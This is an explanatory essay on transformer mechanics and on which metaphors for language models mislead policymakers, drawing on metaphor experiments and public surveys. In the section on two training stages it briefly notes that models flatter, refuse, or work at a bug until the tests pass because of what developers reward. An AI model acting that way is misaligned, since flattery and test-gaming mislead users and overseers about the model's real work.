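# Metaphors for how transformers work: which mislead policymakers and which help

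## How a transformer turns a prompt into text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their underlying design, the transformer, comes from a translation project at Google. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that relies on an operation called attention instead of processing text word by word, as earlier systems did.

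Legislators, regulators and judges usually learn about transformers through comparisons rather than mathematics. They hear that the model reads, pays attention, remembers, thinks, or finishes sentences like a phone keyboard. Each comparison suggests conclusions, for instance about what a company has stored or what a machine can intend, and whether those conclusions hold depends on what the model computes. Nearly all of that computation is multiplication and addition, and the short prompt "The capital of France is" is enough to show the steps.

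### From text to vectors

A small program first cuts the prompt into tokens, the chunks of text the model handles as single units. Common words usually get a token each, so this prompt becomes five tokens. Rare words break into several tokens. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training. Vaswani and colleagues used about 37,000 for English and German, and the Chinese company DeepSeek uses 128,000 in the models it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

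Every token has a number that identifies a row in a large table. That row is a list of numbers, called a vector, and the rest of the model receives only this vector. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,560 entries. The original transformer also added a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence.

At this point the vector for "is" contains nothing about France. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that a transformer with nothing between this first table and the output could predict each token only from the one before it. It could predict "Obama" after "Barack", but after "is" it could predict only whatever most often follows "is". To get to "Paris", the model needs layers that move information from "France" to the end of the prompt.

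### The running vector

Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers. One vector per token position runs up through all of them, and researchers call it the residual stream. Each layer takes these vectors as input, computes something from them and adds the result back. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer ℓ in one line:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

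The vector that leaves the top layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers added. Elhage and colleagues describe layers as "reading" from the stream and "writing" to it, and the terms are still used. Reading means multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights, and writing means adding another vector to it.

The formula adds the output of attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of the feed-forward computation, which works on each position separately.

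### Attention, computed once

For attention, the model multiplies each position's vector by three matrices of weights, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Raschka, in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, glosses the query as what a token is looking for, the key as what each token offers for matching, and the value as the information that gets mixed in. That is a good way to remember the names, though nothing in the arithmetic looks for anything. The model takes the dot product of a query with each key (multiply entry by entry, then sum), turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values:

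$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the number of entries in a key. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results.

This example uses three positions from the prompt and made-up vectors with d = 4, so √d = 2. The query at "is" equals (2, 0, 2, 0).

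| Position | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (10, 0) |
| France | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (0, 10) |
| is | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (5, 5) |

The output is the weighted average of the values:

$$0.114\,(10,0) + 0.844\,(0,10) + 0.042\,(5,5) \approx (1.35,\ 8.65)$$

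One more matrix brings this back to full length, and the model adds the result to the running vector at "is". Most of what it adds came from "France". Without the division by √d, the weight on "France" would have been 0.98. Vaswani and colleagues included the division because they suspected that long vectors produce large dot products, which push softmax to such extremes that training can hardly adjust the weights.

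In a language model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the calculation for "France" can use "The", "capital" and "of" but not "is". Each layer also runs many attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer has eight heads per layer, and the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 128. The name "attention" makes it look easier than it is to judge how far a table of attention weights explains an answer.

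Researchers can observe information moving between positions in a working model. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, gave Gemma-3-4B five worked examples followed by a country, which the model answers with the capital. They ran the prompt for Russia and, at one layer, replaced the vector at the country's position with the one the model computes there for Japan. Up to layer 21, this changed the answer to Tokyo. From layer 22 on, the answer stayed Moscow because later positions already carried the information about the country.

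### Feed-forward computation

After attention, each layer passes the vector at every position through the layer's own small neural network. In the original design, this network multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces any negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The layer uses the same two matrices for every position, and processes each position independently in this step.

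In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) isolated one such step in GPT-2 Medium, a much older model. They applied the model's output step at every layer to see which token the running vector at the last position would give if the model stopped there. For a question about the capital of Poland, the vector decoded to "Poland" at layer 18. The feed-forward part of layer 19 then added its result, and the sum decoded to "Warsaw". Adding the same result to a vector that stood for China gave "Beijing". Adding it also worked, less reliably, in strings of unrelated words that gave no hint that a capital was wanted. The right city ranked first in 21% of these cases, and its typical rank rose from about tenth to third.

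For questions with an extra step, such as the capital of the country that contains a given city, Gemma-3-4B seems to use the country represented at the city's own position. Zahedi and colleagues could decode the country there from as early as layer 7, and swapping it could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. They could also decode the country at the last position, but their edits showed that the model did not use it there. This seems to differ from a process in which attention fetches the country and a feed-forward layer near the end looks up the capital. Where a fact gets looked up depends on training rather than on the transformer design, so it can differ from model to model.

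### From the last vector to a word, and round again

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the last position and multiplies it by a final matrix. This yields one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma-3-4B gave "Austin" a probability of 92%. All the other tokens in the vocabulary, including nonsensical ones, shared the remaining 8%.

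The network's computation ends with this list. A few lines of ordinary code then choose one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The random draw is why the same question can get different answers. The code appends the chosen token to the text and the network runs again, now with "The capital of France is Paris" as input. The model processes its own output with the same operations as the user's words. This repeats until the code chooses a special end token or the text reaches a limit. From the second round on, the model reuses the keys and values it has already computed for earlier positions, which are stored in the KV cache.

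So anyone with the weights can reproduce each of these steps exactly. It is much harder to explain why these weights turn "France" into "Paris", and the experiments above account for only small parts of the answer.

### How current models depart from the plain design

The 2017 transformer had one half to process the source sentence and another to produce the translation. Most language models keep only the second half, which is their most obvious difference from the original and predates GPT-2. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds recent models surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2, which dates from 2019, but several of the details above now need qualifying.

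Many large models have replaced the single feed-forward network in a layer with hundreds of alternatives, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, runs 16 of its 896 experts, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. An expert is a block of weights inside one layer, though the name suggests a human specialist such as a lawyer or doctor. The model chooses experts anew at each layer and for each token.

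Attention has changed more. The computation needed to compare every position with every earlier one grows with the square of the text's length, so developers avoid doing it in every layer. Five out of six layers in Gemma 3 cover only the most recent 1,024 tokens. Some layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro merge the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry and then use only the 1,024 entries that score highest; others merge every 128 tokens into one entry. In Kimi K3, three out of four layers keep a running summary of fixed size, and only the fourth applies attention to the full text. Such models do not necessarily process every sentence of a long document in the same detail, even when the document fits within the advertised limit.

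The running sum also has variants. DeepSeek-V4 carries a stream four times as wide. Kimi K3 uses a weighted sum instead of a plain one, and computes for each token how much every earlier block of layers should count. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that in a plain sum, each layer's share shrinks as the stack gets deeper. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports only slightly better results for about 4% more training cost, but the change has spread to other models, such as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Some developers, including DeepSeek and the makers of *Motif 3* (2026), also train the model to predict more than one token ahead.

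All these examples come from models with published weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish most of the design of their leading models, so confident claims about how GPT-6 or Claude works inside rely partly on analogy with open models. The outer loop is more certain. Tokens become vectors, the layers update them, and the model outputs probabilities from which software picks the next token.

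### Weights, context window and activations

Metaphors tend to run together three things that the walk-through kept apart.

The weights are the numbers in the matrices. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers. They are the same for every user and question, and they can be copied as a file. They contain everything the model retains from its training data, including any passages it can reproduce word for word.

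The context window is the text the model can use at one time: the developer's instructions, the conversation, any documents, and the model's own output so far. In DeepSeek-V4 it holds up to a million tokens. If a user corrects the model in the middle of a chat, the correction enters the context window and can affect every later token in that chat. It does not change the weights, and the next user's conversation starts without it.

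Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. For our five tokens, the running vectors alone in Gemma-3-4B come to 5 × 34 × 2,560, or about 435,000 numbers, and a different prompt gives different ones. When researchers report finding "Texas" inside a model, they usually mean they decoded it from the activations during one run.

A company can keep activations after a request ends. The KV cache consists of activations, and DeepSeek writes it to disk so that later requests with the same opening text can reuse it. The model doesn't need the file once a request ends, but the company may still have data computed from someone's text. This storage is part of how DeepSeek runs its service, and no one could infer it from the design of a transformer.

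### Two stages of training

Training starts with essentially random weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes existing text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually follows. If that token is "Paris", the penalty is 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of 10% and 0.1 if the model gave it 90%. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. DeepSeek pre-trained its larger V4 model this way on 33 trillion tokens.

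The result continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, since exam papers look like that.

The second stage, post-training, changes what the model tends to write. It usually begins with example answers for the model to imitate, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more probable. The scores may come from human ratings, from another model trained to judge, or from a check on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. DeepSeek used this process to train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities on text that the single model had written.

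Moonshot's next release shows how much this stage can matter. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3 and different mainly in its post-training, which used far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot reported gains on many benchmarks. It also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working code that attacks software flaws.

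After the second stage of training, a model still assigns a probability to each possible next token, but the probabilities also reflect which answers earned high scores, so they no longer estimate how an existing document would continue. Many descriptions of language models, such as "It predicts the next word of internet text", are out of date because they fit a model that has gone through only the first stage. When a current model flatters, refuses, or works at a bug until the tests pass, the reason lies partly in its training texts and partly in what the developer chose to reward.

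### The model and the product around it

People who say they asked "the model" have nearly always used a product, and other software produced much of what they saw. When a chatbot searches the web, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and a separate program runs the search and pastes the results into the context window. When a chatbot greets a user by name weeks later, the company has usually saved notes in a database and inserted them ahead of the conversation. Filters that block dangerous requests may also be separate programs that check the model's input or output. Raschka similarly describes coding agents as a language model plus tools, memory and access to the project's files.

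Very different systems can therefore use the same weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through a chat site, a desktop agent, a coding tool and a direct interface for programmers. In November 2026 it put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro online, which lets others deploy the model independently (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). People who download the weights get the results of training, but not Moonshot's search tool, filters or stored user notes, which remain on its servers.

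Test results need the same care. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with leading American models on cyberattack tasks and warns that the evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. A government can use such a score to judge what a model could do if someone stole its weights or the safeguards failed. To learn what a subscriber can get the product to do, it needs a test with the safeguards on.

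## What makes a metaphor misleading

Only some comparisons for language models are mechanistic metaphors, meaning comparisons about how a model works inside. "It completes text like a phone keyboard" is one, and anyone who knows the steps from prompt to token can check it. "It's a tool" describes what people use a model for, and applies equally well to a hammer. "An arms race" and "an FDA for AI" (after the US agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them) are about how governments should treat the technology.

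The distinction between purpose and mechanism matters because claims about each need different evidence. Whether AI needs a licensing agency depends on the likely harms, the effects of delay and who would staff it, and details about attention heads won't settle that. Whether a company can remove one person's details from a model depends heavily on how the weights encode them. People move from claims about purpose to claims about mechanism without noticing. A minister who hears "it's only a tool" may conclude that the model never does anything its user didn't ask for, but the phrase doesn't support that claim about the model's behaviour.

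### Where mechanistic metaphors sit among 55 analogies

*AI is Like…*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, sorts 55 comparisons from expert, policy and public debate into five themes.

| Theme | What the terms describe | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | brain, black box, alien |
| Operation | How AI works | autocomplete on steroids, optimisation process, agent |
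| Relation | How people relate to AI | tool, animal, blurry JPEG of the web |
| Function | What people use AI for | adviser, weapon, critical strategic asset |
| Impact | Risks, benefits and side effects | societal pollutant, driver of catastrophic risk |

Most metaphors about mechanism fall under Maas's theme of operation, but some fall under other themes, and some under operation are mainly about something else. Maas puts "blurry JPEG of the web" under relation, next to "mirror to humanity", as an object that reveals something about culture. Yet it makes one of the most specific claims about mechanism on the list. A JPEG is a compressed image that has lost some detail, so the phrase implies that the weights hold a compressed and degraded copy of the training text. "Brain", under essence, also suggests a good deal about inner workings. "Foundation model" is under operation, though it mainly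 conveys that companies build other products on top of the model. The themes are useful for a first sort, but decisions depend on the conclusions people draw from each metaphor.

Maas treats comparisons with institutions separately. Proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or of CERN, the physics laboratory, involve assumptions about AI as well as a structure for the institution. An agency modelled on the IAEA, for instance, makes most sense if AI has something like uranium that inspectors can count.

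### Four questions to ask of a metaphor

Maas argues that a metaphor cannot, in a sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems right for "critical strategic asset". But people draw conclusions about the model from a mechanistic metaphor, and those conclusions are true or false whatever the status of the metaphor itself. A conclusion that a metaphor invites its audience to draw is a licensed inference, and it is the thing to test:

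1. What does the metaphor lead people to infer?
2. Is the inference true of the model?
3. Does a decision depend on it?
4. Does a better description exist at similar cost?

A speaker's intentions don't determine what an audience infers from a metaphor. An engineer who mentions a model's "memory" may mean the KV cache, while a lawyer in the room thinks of a file about a person. Whether the inference is true depends on what the model computes, and often on whether people mean the model or the product around it.

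A metaphor misleads in a way that matters when people infer something false from it and act on that inference. Correcting an inference that nobody acts on is pedantry. Every description leaves something out. The formula for attention is exact, but a committee with ten minutes to spare can't use it, so it is fairer to compare a metaphor with another sentence of about the same length and difficulty.

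### One model, two descriptions

Suppose a hospital is buying a chatbot whose model finished training in March, and the vendor tells the managers that the model "left school in March". The metaphor is literally false, since training has very little in common with school, but it does no harm. The managers would correctly infer that the model contains nothing about a drug approved in June, and they would sensibly pay for the version that searches current guidelines.

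The vendor could instead tell the managers that the model is "frozen", which is about as accurate as one word can be for fixed weights. They might infer that a chatbot that passed their safety tests in April will behave the same way in October, and skip the next round of tests. But the vendor can rewrite the instructions, replace the search tool or loosen a filter, any of which can change the answers without changing the weights. An accurate metaphor can therefore lead to a bad decision. Saying "The model is frozen, but we keep updating the product around it" would probably have prompted a retest.

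The phrase "left school" becomes misleading if the managers are making a different decision. People who leave school go on learning at work, so managers may expect the chatbot to learn the hospital's procedures from staff corrections. It won't, because a correction in one conversation does not change the weights. The test therefore applies to a phrase, an audience and a decision together.

### Electricity and crime

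Misleading metaphors matter because people use metaphors to reason. In an early sign of this, the psychologists Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner found in 1983 that people who pictured electricity as flowing water made mistakes on different circuits from people who pictured it as a moving crowd. Electricity is a close parallel to a transformer because in both cases laypeople have to reason about a mechanism that nobody can see.

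*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) tested the idea on policy instead of physics. In the study, 485 students read a short report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of students who read the beast version proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. The others proposed social reforms such as better schools. In a second experiment, the reports differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap was nearly the same. Only 3% of the students identified the metaphor as influential, while most pointed to the crime figures.

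The same paper found limits to the effect. When some participants only supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a version without either word, their answers did not differ. Moving the metaphor from the first sentence of the report to the last also removed the effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how readers take in the facts that follow it. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) found an effect again when people chose from a list of measures instead of proposing their own.

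In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments with that list and found no effect in any of them. They added a version that called crime simply "a problem", which the original experiments had lacked. They also wrote versions without the report's other figurative phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", in case those were influencing readers. Their first three experiments had about 250 participants each and only a 27–28% chance of detecting a small effect, so they ran a fourth with 1,026.

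| Experiment | People analysed | Outcome | Beast | Virus | No metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, metaphor throughout | 455 | Proposed enforcement | 74% | 56% | not tested |
| Same paper, one word | 246 | Proposed enforcement | 71% | 54% | not tested |
| Same paper, one word | 178 | Chose to investigate police or prisons | 40% | 22% | not tested |
| Same paper, one word at the end | 172 | Chose to investigate police or prisons | 31% | 36% | not tested |
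| Steen and colleagues 2014, largest experiment | 1,026 | Ranked an enforcement measure first | 53% | 55% | 56% |

In the largest experiment, people who read the beast metaphor favoured enforcement slightly less than those who read the virus metaphor, the opposite of the expected effect. Steen and colleagues' main measure counts how many of a person's top two choices are enforcement measures. It averaged 1.05 for beast readers and 1.09 for virus readers, a gap of about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

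Reading about crime changed people's preferences whichever word the text used. In the two experiments that also measured preferences beforehand, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among Americans.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, reported that public opinion on crime had shifted but that metaphors still influenced how people reasoned about it. They stressed the need for up-to-date measures of opinion and carefully controlled materials. Even if they are right, an effect that appears only with some materials is a weak basis for claims about legislation. Writing about AI metaphors still regularly cites the crime experiments. Maas's review cites them too, but notes that most participants who read the virus metaphor also preferred enforcement.

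The electricity result may be the better guide to AI. Most people have views on crime before they read about Addison, so a single word is only one influence alongside those views. Few people have a prior view on how a neural network produces the name of a capital city, so a metaphor may be all they have to reason with. To test this conjecture, an experiment would need to teach two groups different metaphors for a language model, then ask about cases where the metaphors imply different answers.

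### How the public pictures a chatbot

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, weighted to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Punya Mishra analysed the public dataset in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). One question was what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt:

| Answer | Share |
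|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing word prediction. Using a chatbot apparently teaches people little about how it works, since a fluent answer looks the same however the software produced it. Respondents were also unsure where the ability to write comes from. Only 39% answered that AI learned it from huge amounts of text, and a third thought programmers had written down the rules.

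Mishra suspects that people who imagine a lookup trust the answers too much. That is plausible, because people expect someone to have put the entries in a database, and a model's weights contain no table of ready answers. But the reported figures don't compare trust among people who hold different pictures. The 45% is also hard to interpret, because the four shares add up to 100%, so people with no settled picture either had to choose one or weren't counted. Some respondents may also have been thinking of products that do search the web before they answer.

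For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked a nationally representative US sample to give, in their own words, the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected 11,790 usable replies over 12 months of surveys between May 2023 and August 2024, and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The most common were tools and brains (10% each), followed by search engines (9%), assistants (8%) and robots (8%), and the least common was thieves (0.5%).

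Asked how AI works, many people instead described what it is for or what dealing with it is like, comparing it to a Swiss Army knife, an assistant or a friend. Search engines, libraries (5%) and mirrors (4%) come closer to describing a mechanism. None of the 20 groups centres on predicting words, although one participant described AI as a computer predicting the next word. The Searchlight respondents were given that answer as an option, and 28% chose it. Far fewer people seem to think of it unprompted, though Cheng and colleagues asked about AI in general rather than chatbots. Over the period, comparisons with computers and search engines became rarer, comparisons with teachers, friends and assistants became more common, and the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%.

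We can't tell exactly what people believe about the software from human-like metaphors. In September 2025 the polling company Verasight asked 353 US adults whether their main AI assistant has intentions. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that 37% said it probably or definitely does and 47% said it probably or definitely does not, with a margin of error of 6.8 points.

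Cheng and colleagues also tested whether people's metaphors for AI were linked to their trust in it. Age, gender, ethnicity, survey date and frequency of AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphor groups explained another 3%, and scoring each metaphor for warmth, competence and human-likeness explained another 6%. Cheng and colleagues rule out causal conclusions. Each person answered only once, and someone who already trusts AI may simply be more likely to call it a friend. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, nevertheless takes the results as evidence of how trust "can be metaphorically manipulated", which the data can't support.

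### Changing the words about AI

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used an experiment to test whether human-like wording changes people's views. They asked Americans about AI before and after giving them seven or eight pages to read. Four groups read real articles about either language models or recommendation systems, edited into a human-like version or a plain one. For example, nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, while nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version. A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The analysis covered 815 people.

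The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, and how well safety tests work. For both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five. On the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, there was weak evidence of an effect.

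The articles about danger changed readers' minds on some questions, making them less positive about AI's impact on society and less confident in safety testing. On societal impact, the data fitted a change of opinion about 147,000 times better than no change.

As with the crime report, the text's content mattered more than its figures of speech. Hou and colleagues note that a single session can't rule out small effects, or effects that build up over years. They also tested human-like wording, not rival descriptions of the mechanism. Readers learn equally little about what happens inside a model whether they are told that nobody knows how models "think" or that nobody knows "the mechanisms behind them". Telling them that a chatbot looks up answers, or that it computes them afresh, changes the content. If content influences people more than wording does, advisers should probably correct false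 claims about mechanism before they worry about verbs like "think".

The 13 outcomes did not include support for regulation. The wording made no clear difference to the two closest outcomes, fear of losing control and confidence in safety testing.

### From the public to policymakers

All these findings come from students, members of online panels and survey respondents, not from samples of legislators, regulators or judges, so they may not carry over to policymakers. A legislator has staff, hears several experts and meets lobbyists with competing comparisons, all of which could weaken the effect of any one metaphor. But a legislator may also hear the same phrase at every hearing for a year, which could strengthen its effect.

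The evidence on policymakers in these reviews comes mostly from documents. Making Science Public reports that researchers found bland metaphors, such as journeys and tools, in the EU's AI Act, and that UNESCO's guidance on AI in education describes AI systems as thinking, reasoning and advising. These findings show that drafters used the words, but not that they would have written different rules without them. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, adds that researchers often build a new classification for each study, define a "frame" inconsistently, and rely on experiments from other fields to make claims about political effects look firmer.

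Maas's historical cases have a similar gap. The US military spent more than a decade describing the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and Maas argues that this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. It may have, but a military facing serious attacks on its networks might well have set up such a command whatever it called the internet.

Court rulings are better evidence, because judges have to give reasons. Maas recounts that in the mid-2000s, US courts hearing censorship cases about search engines tended to reason by analogy to older technologies such as the newspaper editorial. The comparison had legal consequences because editorials have strong free-speech protection. Anyone can read the ruling and check which conclusion rested on the comparison.

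## Reading and writing one word at a time

A language model writes its answer roughly word by word, much as a person would. The natural assumption that it also reads the prompt from left to right, like a person, is mostly wrong.

### A prompt goes in all at once

When a model reads the prompt "The capital of France is", each layer processes all five positions at the same time. (Software may split a very long prompt into chunks, mainly to save memory.) A prompt of a thousand tokens passes through the same number of layers as a prompt of five. Earlier translation systems were slower because they had to finish processing one word before starting the next.

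Word order still matters, because each position can use only itself and earlier positions. In "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed", the vectors at "bank" are identical at every layer, since nothing after "bank" can affect them. A person who had imagined a building with cashiers would go back and correct the picture on reaching "steep". The model leaves the vector at "bank" unchanged and combines the two words at "steep", which usually works just as well.

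If a caseworker pastes in a forty-page file and types a question underneath, the model computes every vector for the file without any information about the question. Only later positions can combine the two, whereas a person could reread the file with the question in mind. If the caseworker puts the question first, every position in the file can draw on it. This is easy to try, but only a test on real files will show whether it improves the answers.

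A transformer writes one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through all the layers. It can process a thousand-token prompt in one pass, but it normally needs a thousand passes to write an answer of the same length. This is why a chatbot can take in a long report within seconds and then write its summary slowly enough for the user to watch the words appear.

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) notes that models trained to predict several tokens ahead can use drafting to generate text in fewer passes. The software guesses a few tokens with little computation, and the model checks them all in a single pass, just as it would process a prompt. The text still grows from left to right, but it can grow by several tokens at a time.

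### What the model receives instead of letters

The reading metaphor also wrongly suggests that a model receives letters. A tokenizer may split "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", an example from the online magazine The Argument. The network then gets three vectors, one per token, and nothing in the input specifies that "berry" contains two r's. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows that other models split the word differently. In 2024, counting the r's in "strawberry" became a popular online example of AI failure. According to The Argument, most models that year miscounted letters about half the time.

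Tokens make spelling harder to learn, but they don't make counting letters impossible, so the usual explanation, that tokens hide the letters, is only partly right. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that letter counts add up across tokens. In "strawberry", "st" has no r, "raw" has one and "berry" has two, which makes three. The list of possible tokens is finite, so the weights could in principle hold the letter counts for every token, and the layers could add them.

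Tests of many words suggest that models also fail at the counting itself. In *CharBench* (2025), accuracy depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokenizer had split the word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models and found their accuracy close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was, so they hardly seem to have been counting. Tokens do matter elsewhere, such as in how models handle English words differently from random strings. *SyntaxBench* (2026) traces this difference to tokenization, whereas others had attributed it to the models' familiarity with English.

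Newer models get around the problem mostly by spelling words out. *SubTokenTest* (2026) found that reasoning models split words into single characters in the intermediate text they write before answering, so that each letter becomes its own token. This can take hundreds of times as many tokens, and OpenAI's o4-mini became much less accurate when the researchers cut its reasoning budget. Reasoning doesn't always help. In *SyntaxBench*, it made one Qwen model slightly worse at recognising palindromes, and none of the 11 combinations of model and mode solved the task of copying the characters between two given positions in a string.

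Correctly counting the r's in "strawberry" is now weak evidence that a model can count letters in general. In April 2026 the official ChatGPT account announced that the chatbot could finally count them, but TechRadar (2026) reported that users soon got wrong answers when they asked about "cranberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes similar failures in leading models in November 2025, including on "strawberry" misspelt with an extra r, and presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question.

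Tokens explain some of the errors models make in spelling, counting letters and picking out characters by position. They don't explain why a model invents a court case, and a miscounted letter is poor evidence of how well the model summarises a report. An office that needs to check the digits of a reference number is better off using an ordinary program, which the model can probably write.

### Three claims in one sentence

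"It just predicts the next word" is probably the most common short description of a language model. Politicians and executives often use the variant "autocomplete". *Metaphors in AI and genomics*, a 2026 post on the blog Making Science Public, recalls that when someone asked what a language model was, people generally described it as "just" a machine "spitting out one probabilistic word after another". The description can refer to the model's output, its training task, or its internal computation, and it fits some of these better than others.

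The claim that a model predicts the next word accurately describes the output of nearly every chatbot in use. More precisely, the "word" is a token, and "predicts" means that the model gives a probability to every possible token.

"Next-word prediction" describes pre-training but not the training that follows. Pre-training uses existing text, so there is always an actual next token for the model to predict. Reinforcement learning has no such token and instead rewards a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long, so "prediction" is an odd word for producing it.

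Pre-training and reinforcement learning also differ in which text the model continues from, and this may affect whether it looks ahead. In pre-training, the model always continues from the real text, even where it would have written something else. If it favours "a" where the text has "an accountant", it is penalised for that one token and then continues from "an". In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own "a". Hanna and Ameisen (2026) suggest in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model may face more pressure to plan when it has to continue from its own poorly planned text, but they did not test this hypothesis.

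As a description of the computation, the sentence doesn't follow from the other two claims, because very different procedures can produce the same probability for the next token. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from early 2026, shows how easily a writer can move from one claim to the other. It starts with a fair sketch of training as repeated guessing, then adds that the model records its wrong guesses in a "statistical word ledger" and consults this ledger when someone asks a question. No such ledger exists. Training adjusts weights, and researchers have to find out what those weights then compute.

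*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a model adding numbers to predict the next token of a citation, which no one would expect from a ledger of word sequences. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and had to write the year next. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. One component inside the model responds to sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and it was active here just as it is for "36+59". When the researchers replaced it with the component that handles 9 plus 9, the model wrote 1998.

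### "It writes one word at a time, so it cannot plan"

This argument sounds like a plain deduction from how the software works. Written out, it needs four steps:

1. The model outputs one token at a time.
2. To choose a token, it computes only what it needs for that token.
3. Planning means computing something about later words before reaching them.
4. Therefore the model cannot plan.

Step 1 is true, and step 3 sets a reasonable minimum for planning. The conclusion depends on step 2, which people rarely state and which step 1 does not support. A chess program, for example, outputs one move at a time but examines positions many moves ahead before choosing it.

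The way training works is a reason to doubt step 2. Later positions draw on the keys and values of earlier ones, so the penalty for missing a rhyme at the end of a line also adjusts the computation at the start. Training on the next token can therefore reward a model for computing something that only becomes useful ten tokens later.

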